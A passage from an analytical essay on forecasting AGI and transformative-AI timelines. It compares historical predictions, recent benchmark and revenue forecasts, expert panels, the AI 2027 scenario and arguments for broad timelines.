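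Economists' recent statements mostly fit this view. In a February 2026 poll by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, nearly 60% of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral interest rate, according to robeco's *Divergent* (2026). Some of them may expect opposing effects to cancel out. In the March 2026 interview, Halperin said the next few years could plausibly resemble the late-1990s technology boom, and that a much greater acceleration was possible in about 20 years.

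### Research that needs few outside customers

Automated AI research could avoid many of these delays. An AI company can use a new model on the day it finishes training it, without waiting for hospitals or regulators, and its researchers already know how to work with AI. The change would barely show up in national statistics. Ten thousand researchers are about one in 16,000 American workers. If they initially produced as much as the average worker, even a tenfold increase in their output would add less than 0.1% to the country's total.

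In slides published by the Bank of England in 2026, the economist Anton Korinek describes an "AI economy" that develops alongside the human one and grows through feedback loops in research. His list of the symptoms of take-off starts with rapid scientific progress, continues with cheaper cognitive labor and self-replicating robots, and ends with rapid economic growth. If he is right about the order, GDP will be one of the last indicators to reflect a take-off. The slides draw on a paper that Korinek wrote with Davidson, Halperin and Tom Houlden about when automated AI research produces explosive growth. Halperin therefore takes this possibility seriously, even though he doubts that investors expect it soon.

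AI companies still depend on the outside economy for chips, electricity and money. Slow adoption would leave them with less revenue to spend on computing power, which could slow their research. Higher interest rates would have a smaller direct effect. An increase of 1.4 percentage points adds $1.4 billion a year to the cost of borrowing $100 billion, while chips bought with that money would lose about $20 billion of value a year if they lasted five years. A collapse in investors' confidence would be much more serious, because companies might be unable to borrow enough at any reasonable rate.

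Slow adoption is therefore stronger evidence against early transformative AI, as Chow and colleagues define it, than against an early superhuman AI researcher. An AI company could automate its research in 2027 while unemployment stayed near 4% and most businesses used AI much as they had the year before. But for growth to reach 30%, the resulting AI would have to build factories, run experiments and get permission to operate in the physical world, where the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe would still apply.

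## How past forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast that puts AGI in 2047. But people have been predicting dates for machine intelligence since 1950, and many shorter-range forecasts have reached their target dates in the past two years. The old predictions were usually too early, while recent ones about test scores, mathematics and AI companies' revenue have more often been too late.

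### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

Alan Turing estimated in 1950 that computers would pass his imitation game 30% of the time by 2000. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. Two years later another founder, Marvin Minsky, thought researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. None of this had happened by the end of the century.

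Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. The predicted date was most often 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the person made the prediction. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

Repeatedly forecasting that AI is "20 years away" can be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has the same chance of arriving every year will give the same median waiting time until it arrives. But if the median wait had been 20 years ever since 1950, the chance of reaching 2012 without human-level AI would have been only about 12%, so people who kept giving this forecast were probably too optimistic.

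Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. She notes in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that their public dataset doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts, which was one clue to the error. People still repeat the finding as proof that experts know nothing about timelines. The correction removes that evidence, but it doesn't show that experts do know something.

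Another weakness of the 15-to-25-year pattern is that people who publish predictions may be unusually optimistic. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists as there were people known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most of those surveyed correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as one prediction. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that the people making these predictions sometimes had different events in mind.

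Later surveys asked for probabilities, which are harder to prove wrong. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would exist by 2022 and a 50% chance that it would exist by 2040. A straight line between those points gives about 19% by 2026, so the median respondent thought human-level AI would probably not exist yet, and it doesn't.

### Todd's review of recent forecasts

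Todd's October 2026 review includes his own forecasts as a member of the LEAP expert panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
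| METR's 80% time horizon | Medians of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd forecast a higher FrontierMath score for 2030 than most of the panel did, yet AI nearly reached it more than three years early. The other figures are mostly accurate, with some qualifications.

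Todd gives a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% by the end of 2025, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%, scored by GPT-5.2 soon after the survey closed. The set it describes has 15 problems, so 33% is five correct answers and 53% would be eight. With so few problems, a score of 33% is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Even 15% is slightly higher than the 14% that the median expert had predicted for a year later.

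Todd also writes that AI reached the expected time horizon of three hours in April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR added the result, for Claude Mythos, on 8 May. The result was above the public's median forecast of three hours but slightly below the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. The same experts expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters expected this in 2028. GPT-6 Astra may have passed eight hours already. Its 50% horizon is about a working week, and if its 80% horizon is between a fifth and a third of that, it is roughly 8 to 13 hours.

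The revenue figure depends on how sales through partners are counted. In October 2026 Axios reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI counted those sales in full. If the July total needs a similar adjustment, the two companies may not have passed $90 billion until a little later. They had passed it by September, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion and OpenAI, on the lower figure, was at about $50 billion.

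Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They follow an S-shaped curve, so going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

A forecaster who extrapolated along an S-shaped curve could still have underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The top score was 2% in late 2024, jumped to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, and was about 41% at the end of 2025. Extrapolating from the score after o3 gives 55% by September 2026, while including the jump gives 91%, close to the actual 94%. The forecaster had to decide whether o3 was a one-off or part of the trend, and couldn't tell from the past scores alone.

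### Unsolved problems in mathematics

A forecast in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was off by much more. According to Todd, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, in September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

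The question's wording makes the error slightly worse. Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible once a top lab could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to, so solving such a problem may have been feasible as early as 2025.

In the 2023 survey, researchers put the same milestone 27 years away, in 2050. They expected AI to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals in 22 years, by 2045. A solution to a Millennium problem would easily meet that standard. They also expected a robot to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, well before AI solved a famous open problem. They got the order of the tasks wrong as well as the dates, so moving every forecast earlier by the same amount wouldn't correct them.

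The LEAP experts did somewhat better. Their median forecasts for a Millennium problem were a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, but they could count proofs in which AI had only given substantial help. They also disagreed widely, and Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them put the chance by 2040 at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new insights.

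Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this result alone doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated. It is more worrying because the forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro erred in the same direction. Simon and Allen Newell made the opposite error in 1958, when they predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years.

### The 2022 tournament and a survey for 2025

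Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the tournament's resolved questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts did better on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
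| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of the four outcomes was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence, with a ratio of about 3 to 1 in the experts' favor. If they were independent, the ratios could be multiplied, giving about 65 to 1. The 3 to 1 ratio is a modest reason to trust the experts' date for advanced AI, 2046, over the superforecasters' 2060.

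The same superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had likewise concluded that models do better than expert judgment.

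Forecasters who followed AI closely did better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
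|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

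The values shown for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include o3's results, which came out after some respondents had answered. The revenue baseline was out of date too. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Even from there, the doubling or tripling in a year that many respondents expected would have brought it to at most $19 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

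An older Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found a similar mix of errors. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in Grace's 2016 survey with events up to about 2023 and judged the pace that researchers had predicted "just right" overall. Forecasters therefore don't underestimate AI consistently enough for a fixed adjustment to correct the error.

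### How *AI 2027* compares with events

*AI 2027* describes events month by month, so it makes unusually many checkable claims. In August 2026, its authors estimated that AI had progressed 70% to 90% as fast since publication as in their story, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate recent forecasts.

The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress runs at 90% of the scenario's pace, the coder would arrive in about May 2027, and at 70%, around the end of that year. Both estimates assume that measurable progress is a good guide to when the coder will arrive.

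The average combines errors in both directions. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, well below Anthropic's $65 billion. But its authors now think AI was speeding up software research less than they had assumed, even at the start of the scenario. The Chinese government pools the country's AI projects in the scenario, but it had not done so by mid-2026. The authors consider public attention to AI their biggest error, because the results of the survey they chose to measure it hardly changed.

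They are also grading their own work, and they left out some predictions whose dates had already passed. The grade predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led them to put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario. Even so, the scenario, which many readers took for science fiction, has been closer to events than most panels' median forecasts.

### Company leaders

AI company leaders made the opposite mistake, though only a small one by Todd's rule of reading their "six months" as six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has a harsher verdict. By September 2026 it had settled five of the 11 prominent predictions it follows, and only one had come true, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were:

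- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by late 2025

The two verdicts differ partly because the Ledger counts a prediction that is a few months late the same as one that is ten years late. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within a range of June to September 2025, which *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* calls "dead wrong". Todd's rule would extend the deadline to about September 2026. By late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, though much of the world's code comes from elsewhere. Amodei's prediction seems wrong as stated but roughly right about the direction and speed of change inside his own industry.

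In 2025, Elon Musk said that superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would otherwise arrive "next year for sure", according to *2025 in AI predictions*. As of December 2026, no public system comes close to that description.

Todd's rule also fails for driverless cars. *Overly Optimistic AI Claims* quotes Musk in 2015 saying complete autonomy was probably less than two years away. Eleven years later, driverless cars still work only in limited areas, so even five times his estimate would have been too short. The technology has partly arrived, though, and Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

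### Growth and jobs

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd similarly wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. Economic data from late 2026 match these expectations.

They deserve less credit for this than they would for correctly forecasting a surprise, because GDP growth and unemployment usually change slowly. A forecaster with no opinion about AI, or one using the tournament's no-change rule, would have predicted the same. Forecasts for 2030 will be a harder test, and the outcome is still open. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by then, while some industry leaders predicted overall unemployment of at least 10% to 20%.

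### From benchmark errors to AGI dates

Forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks may also be underestimating progress toward AGI, but the size of the correction depends heavily on how it is made. Todd's FrontierMath forecast implied that AI would need about five years from the summer of 2025 to reach a nearly perfect score, and AI almost reached one in a little over a year. Moving the LEAP experts' conditional AGI median of 2050 earlier by the same three or four years gives about 2046. If AGI instead arrives five times as fast as they expect, as happened with FrontierMath, the date is about 2031.

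The record gives no reason to prefer either of these. The LEAP experts also made their AGI forecast in spring 2026, when they already knew about many of these surprises and could have allowed for them.

There is some direct evidence that accuracy on benchmarks is a poor guide to whose AGI dates are better. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that the group as a whole was about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030. That is only weak support for the 2030 date, since people can predict the same scores and disagree about how much those scores matter.

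Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, people whose short-run forecasts had been more accurate didn't differ noticeably from less accurate forecasters in their views about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

Benchmarks also overrepresent the kinds of task that AI companies train for, and researchers retire a test once AI has mastered it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI systems now take only months to master tests that were meant to stay hard for years. A forecaster who is repeatedly surprised by such results has good reason to expect faster progress on the next test, but less reason to expect robots to do an electrician's work sooner.

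Forecasts were also too slow in some areas besides software and mathematics. The AI Digest forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, which it did. They and the superforecasters also underestimated revenue, which depends on customers finding AI useful enough to pay for.

The forecasts that most clearly expected progress too soon were about replacing a whole occupation, such as radiology, or working in the physical world, as driverless cars do. This could change, as the median LEAP expert expects driverless cars to go from 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024 to 20% by the end of 2030. For now, the record is a better reason to move up forecasts of automated AI research, which is largely software and mathematics, than forecasts of HLMI, which also requires machines that can do physical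 work such as wiring a house.

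## Why forecasters disagree

The main current forecasts are up to ninety years apart, and the track record of past forecasts doesn't settle which one to believe. Dates in this table are medians unless the entry gives a probability or a range.

| Source | Date made | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
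| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | The same |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | None stated |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July to October 2026 | General AI, including a robotics test | November 2030 | None, but someone has to run the tests |
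| Toby Ord | 2026 | TAI, by his own definition | 2038 | None stated |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI, the expert panel's version | 2047 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | The same | 2050 | The same |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
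| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | FAOL | 2116 | None stated |

Some of these gaps, such as the 69 years between the HLMI and FAOL dates in Grace's survey, come from wording alone. But Sarma and colleagues find that even people who agree on definitions, have similar training, work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### From 2050 to 2027

The expert panel's date for AGI is 23 years later than the AI Futures date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). SAR is a narrower target because it only has to do one company's AI research. The panel's AGI has to cover every mainly non-physical occupation and meet conditions on cost, commercial release and the panel's agreement.

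Forecasters differ on how many years those extra requirements add. In the AI Futures forecast, AI could match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks soon after SAR, perhaps in 2028. If commercial release, lower prices and the panel's agreement took another three years, the panel's AGI would arrive in about 2031, and the definitions would account for only four of the 23 years. Someone who thinks AI research is unusually easy to automate might expect SAR in 2030 and the panel's AGI in 2050. The definitions would then account for 20 of the 23 years.

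Even a long delay in recognizing AGI would leave a large disagreement between the forecasts. The panel's median answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The AI Futures forecasts give a 35% to 65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. If the panel took eleven years to accept that TED-AI was AGI, those forecasts would imply a 35% to 65% chance of AGI by the panel's standard before 2039, still well above 20%.

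The panel answered in spring 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so part of the gap may be due to newer evidence. As late as August, Kokotajlo gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The panel would probably give earlier dates now too, but its experts had barely changed their ratings of AI's impact by 2040 in the nine months before they answered, when progress was also fast.

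The panel is also less conservative than the 2050 date suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its experts gave, on average, a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of agriculture, and another 11% that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of something close to Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but many panelists seem to expect enormous effects from AI before the panel agrees that AGI exists.

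### Whether current methods are enough

Sarma and colleagues identify three disagreements that differing definitions don't explain. One, which they call arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting, is whether developers can reach general capability by giving current deep learning methods more computing power and data.

People who think current methods can lead to AGI point out that performance has improved predictably as computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, and that the resulting models are competent in many fields. Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. Developers may also run short of high-quality human text, which by one estimate they will use up between 2026 and 2032. A stronger criticism is that current systems can't invent the methods that would have to replace them.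 If so, automating AI research with these systems wouldn't lead to AGI without new ideas from people.

Critics often cite a survey by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers. Landymore reported in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, but the 76% probably comes from far fewer people, because respondents chose which themes to answer questions about. Only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is based on about 150 to 170 people. Random sampling error would then be about seven percentage points either way, which still leaves a clear majority.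 However, people who chose to answer questions about AGI may not be typical of the field.

The question was also about a method rather than a date, so a researcher who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2028 could have answered "very unlikely".

Since the survey, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. In March 2025, Todd predicted that larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and better software for agents would all keep improving AI through 2028. All four were still doing so in October 2026. By then, AI had also solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only reproduce patterns from their training data.

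But this doesn't prove the 76% wrong, because much of the progress came from better methods. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. The respondents may have been right that scaling alone wouldn't be enough, but anyone who read their answer as a forecast of slow progress was wrong. Whether the respondents were right depends partly on whether reinforcement learning on this scale counted as a "current approach" in early 2025.

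Sarma and colleagues suggest that the best test will be whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle truly unfamiliar tasks. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and 10^26 operations would cost about $200 million at the prices Cotra assumed for that year. Those models, at least, were not trained at the scale of the proposed test. AI has now solved unfamiliar problems in mathematics, where the goal is clear and a computer can often check the answer. There is much less evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems where success is a matter of judgment.

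### How fast AI spreads and how sharply progress speeds up

Forecasters also disagree about how quickly capable AI would change the economy. Current data fit both fast and slow forecasts, according to Sarma and colleagues. People have adopted AI very quickly without a clear effect on national statistics. This could mean that AI is slow to change how organizations work, or that organizations still face the early costs of reorganizing and will see the gains later. The statistics from late 2026 can be interpreted in the same two ways.

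The underlying dispute is whether much more capable AI would overcome the obstacles to its own adoption, for example by learning how a particular office works without anyone redesigning the job around it. Data on weaker systems can't settle this. The answer matters a great deal for forecasts of transformative AI but hardly at all for forecasts of SAR, because a company can use SAR internally.

Forecasters also disagree about how sharply progress will speed up once AI does most AI research. The researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles in four years before it ever doubles in one. Even this requires growth of about 19% a year during the four-year doubling. Others expect AI to go from human level to far beyond it within months or weeks, possibly inside a company and before the economy changes much. A third group thinks limits on hardware, data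 or ideas could leave a decade or more between automated AI research and superintelligence.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence on this question. Before it came out, Sarma and colleagues warned that companies might need more automation just to maintain their pace. METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled is evidence against that explanation, at least at Anthropic.

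They also propose a trigger for policymakers. If AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, the assumptions behind longer timelines need revising. If the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "led" kept growing along the S-shaped curve described earlier, it reached 50% in late October 2026. If it grew in a straight line instead, it reaches 50% in February 2027. Leading a task may be less demanding than substantially automating it, and the share is one company's own measure. Still, a government that had adopted the trigger should already be checking whether AI companies have reached it.

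### When methods share the same evidence

Surveys, prediction platforms and compute models have all moved toward earlier dates. These methods are much less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest when they argue that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal".

METR's time horizons alone have influenced several forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their original model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier after METR revised its data, and the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its panel to forecast the same benchmark. Metaculus users often change their forecasts after major model releases, and investors read the same announcements.

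Some people are also involved in more than one of these efforts. Todd reviews other people's forecasts and is a member of the expert panel. Cotra built the biological anchors model and now works at METR. Cotra and Kokotajlo both gave feedback on the report by Sarma and colleagues.

A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose n methods have errors of the same typical size, and any two methods' errors have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent methods:

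n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five forecasting methods count as five independent estimates only if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.5, the five count as about 1.7 independent estimates, and even an unlimited number of methods would count as only two. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI forecasts, but it is probably well above zero.

Many forecasters have moved to earlier dates because benchmark scores have risen faster than most people expected. This shift is evidence for earlier dates, but it should count as roughly one piece of evidence rather than one per forecaster, since they are responding to the same scores. If the benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is for ordinary work, many of the forecasts are too early for the same reason.

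Long-term interest rates and national statistics depend less on benchmarks and give little support to forecasts of explosive growth soon, but they are poor tests of a forecast for SAR. Company revenue may be a better check because it depends on what customers will pay for. In August, Lifland and colleagues added revenue to their model as another way to estimate the requirements for an automated coder.

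Spending on data centers is harder to interpret. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing the most are often the ones making the boldest predictions, so their investments don't independently confirm those predictions. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind a rival, even if it doubts that AGI is close.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

AI Futures' 2027 date for SAR assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". That assumption matters more now that people in the industry have called for a slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios'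 *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and 10% if companies or governments do. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

This person thinks SAR is likely in 2027 if there is no slowdown, but unlikely by then overall. With these numbers, any chance of a slowdown above 20% brings the overall probability below 50%.

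A slowdown is probably most likely if AI improves very fast, because that would alarm people the most. Allowing for a slowdown therefore reduces the chance of very early dates more than the chance of late ones. But a slowdown can't explain most of the difference from the expert panel. A two-year pause would move SAR from 2027 to 2029, and only a pause lasting decades would move it close to 2050.

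Lifland and colleagues also want their AI Futures forecast to help bring about a slowdown. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies aren't on track to make an SAR reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If companies do pause and 2027 passes without an SAR, that won't show the forecast was wrong. Observers would have to judge it by how fast AI was improving before the pause.

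### The argument for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that people shouldn't choose between short and long timelines. Because so many well-informed people disagree, he thinks anyone with a narrow range of dates must be giving too little weight to the chance that someone else understands the evidence better.

Ord adds that many forecasters are already very uncertain. At the time, Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, but its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo put the chance of arrival at 28% during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 37% later. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three years to 100.

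Disagreement is only part of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half the variation in its experts' forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. If this refers to variance, resolving every disagreement would reduce the standard deviation by only about 30%, since the square root of a half is about 0.71.

Ord warns officials not to use this uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever plausible date is most convenient or to wait for the experts to agree. He wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, but thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. Since he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, the book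 keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

Shorter timelines change that calculation a lot. The AI Futures estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. If a five-year project becomes useless once such AI exists, someone at the top of that range should expect it to keep at most 35% of its value, and someone at the bottom should expect at most 65%.

People who think the evidence now favors short timelines can object that Ord gives too much weight to disagreement. They can argue that direct measurements of AI speeding up research should count for more than the opinions of experts who answered before seeing them. This is a fair reason to move probability toward early dates, but a weaker reason to rule out late ones. The measurements come mostly from one company, and they greatly surprised the AI Futures forecasters, who should therefore be less sure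 of what comes next.

A critic could also accept the wide distribution but disagree about how to act on it. Early arrival may be more dangerous, and fewer people are working on AI risk now than will be later, so an extra person can make more difference by preparing for it. Early arrival is also easier to plan for, because the world would still resemble the present. Ord accepts some of this, and agrees that people should prepare for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify.

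Supporters of this second objection add that work aimed at short timelines will usually still be useful if AI takes longer. That seems right for work like better safety tests, which developers could use in either case. It is less convincing for training researchers or building institutions, because those take years, and people who put them off until the early dates have passed will have lost the time they spent waiting.
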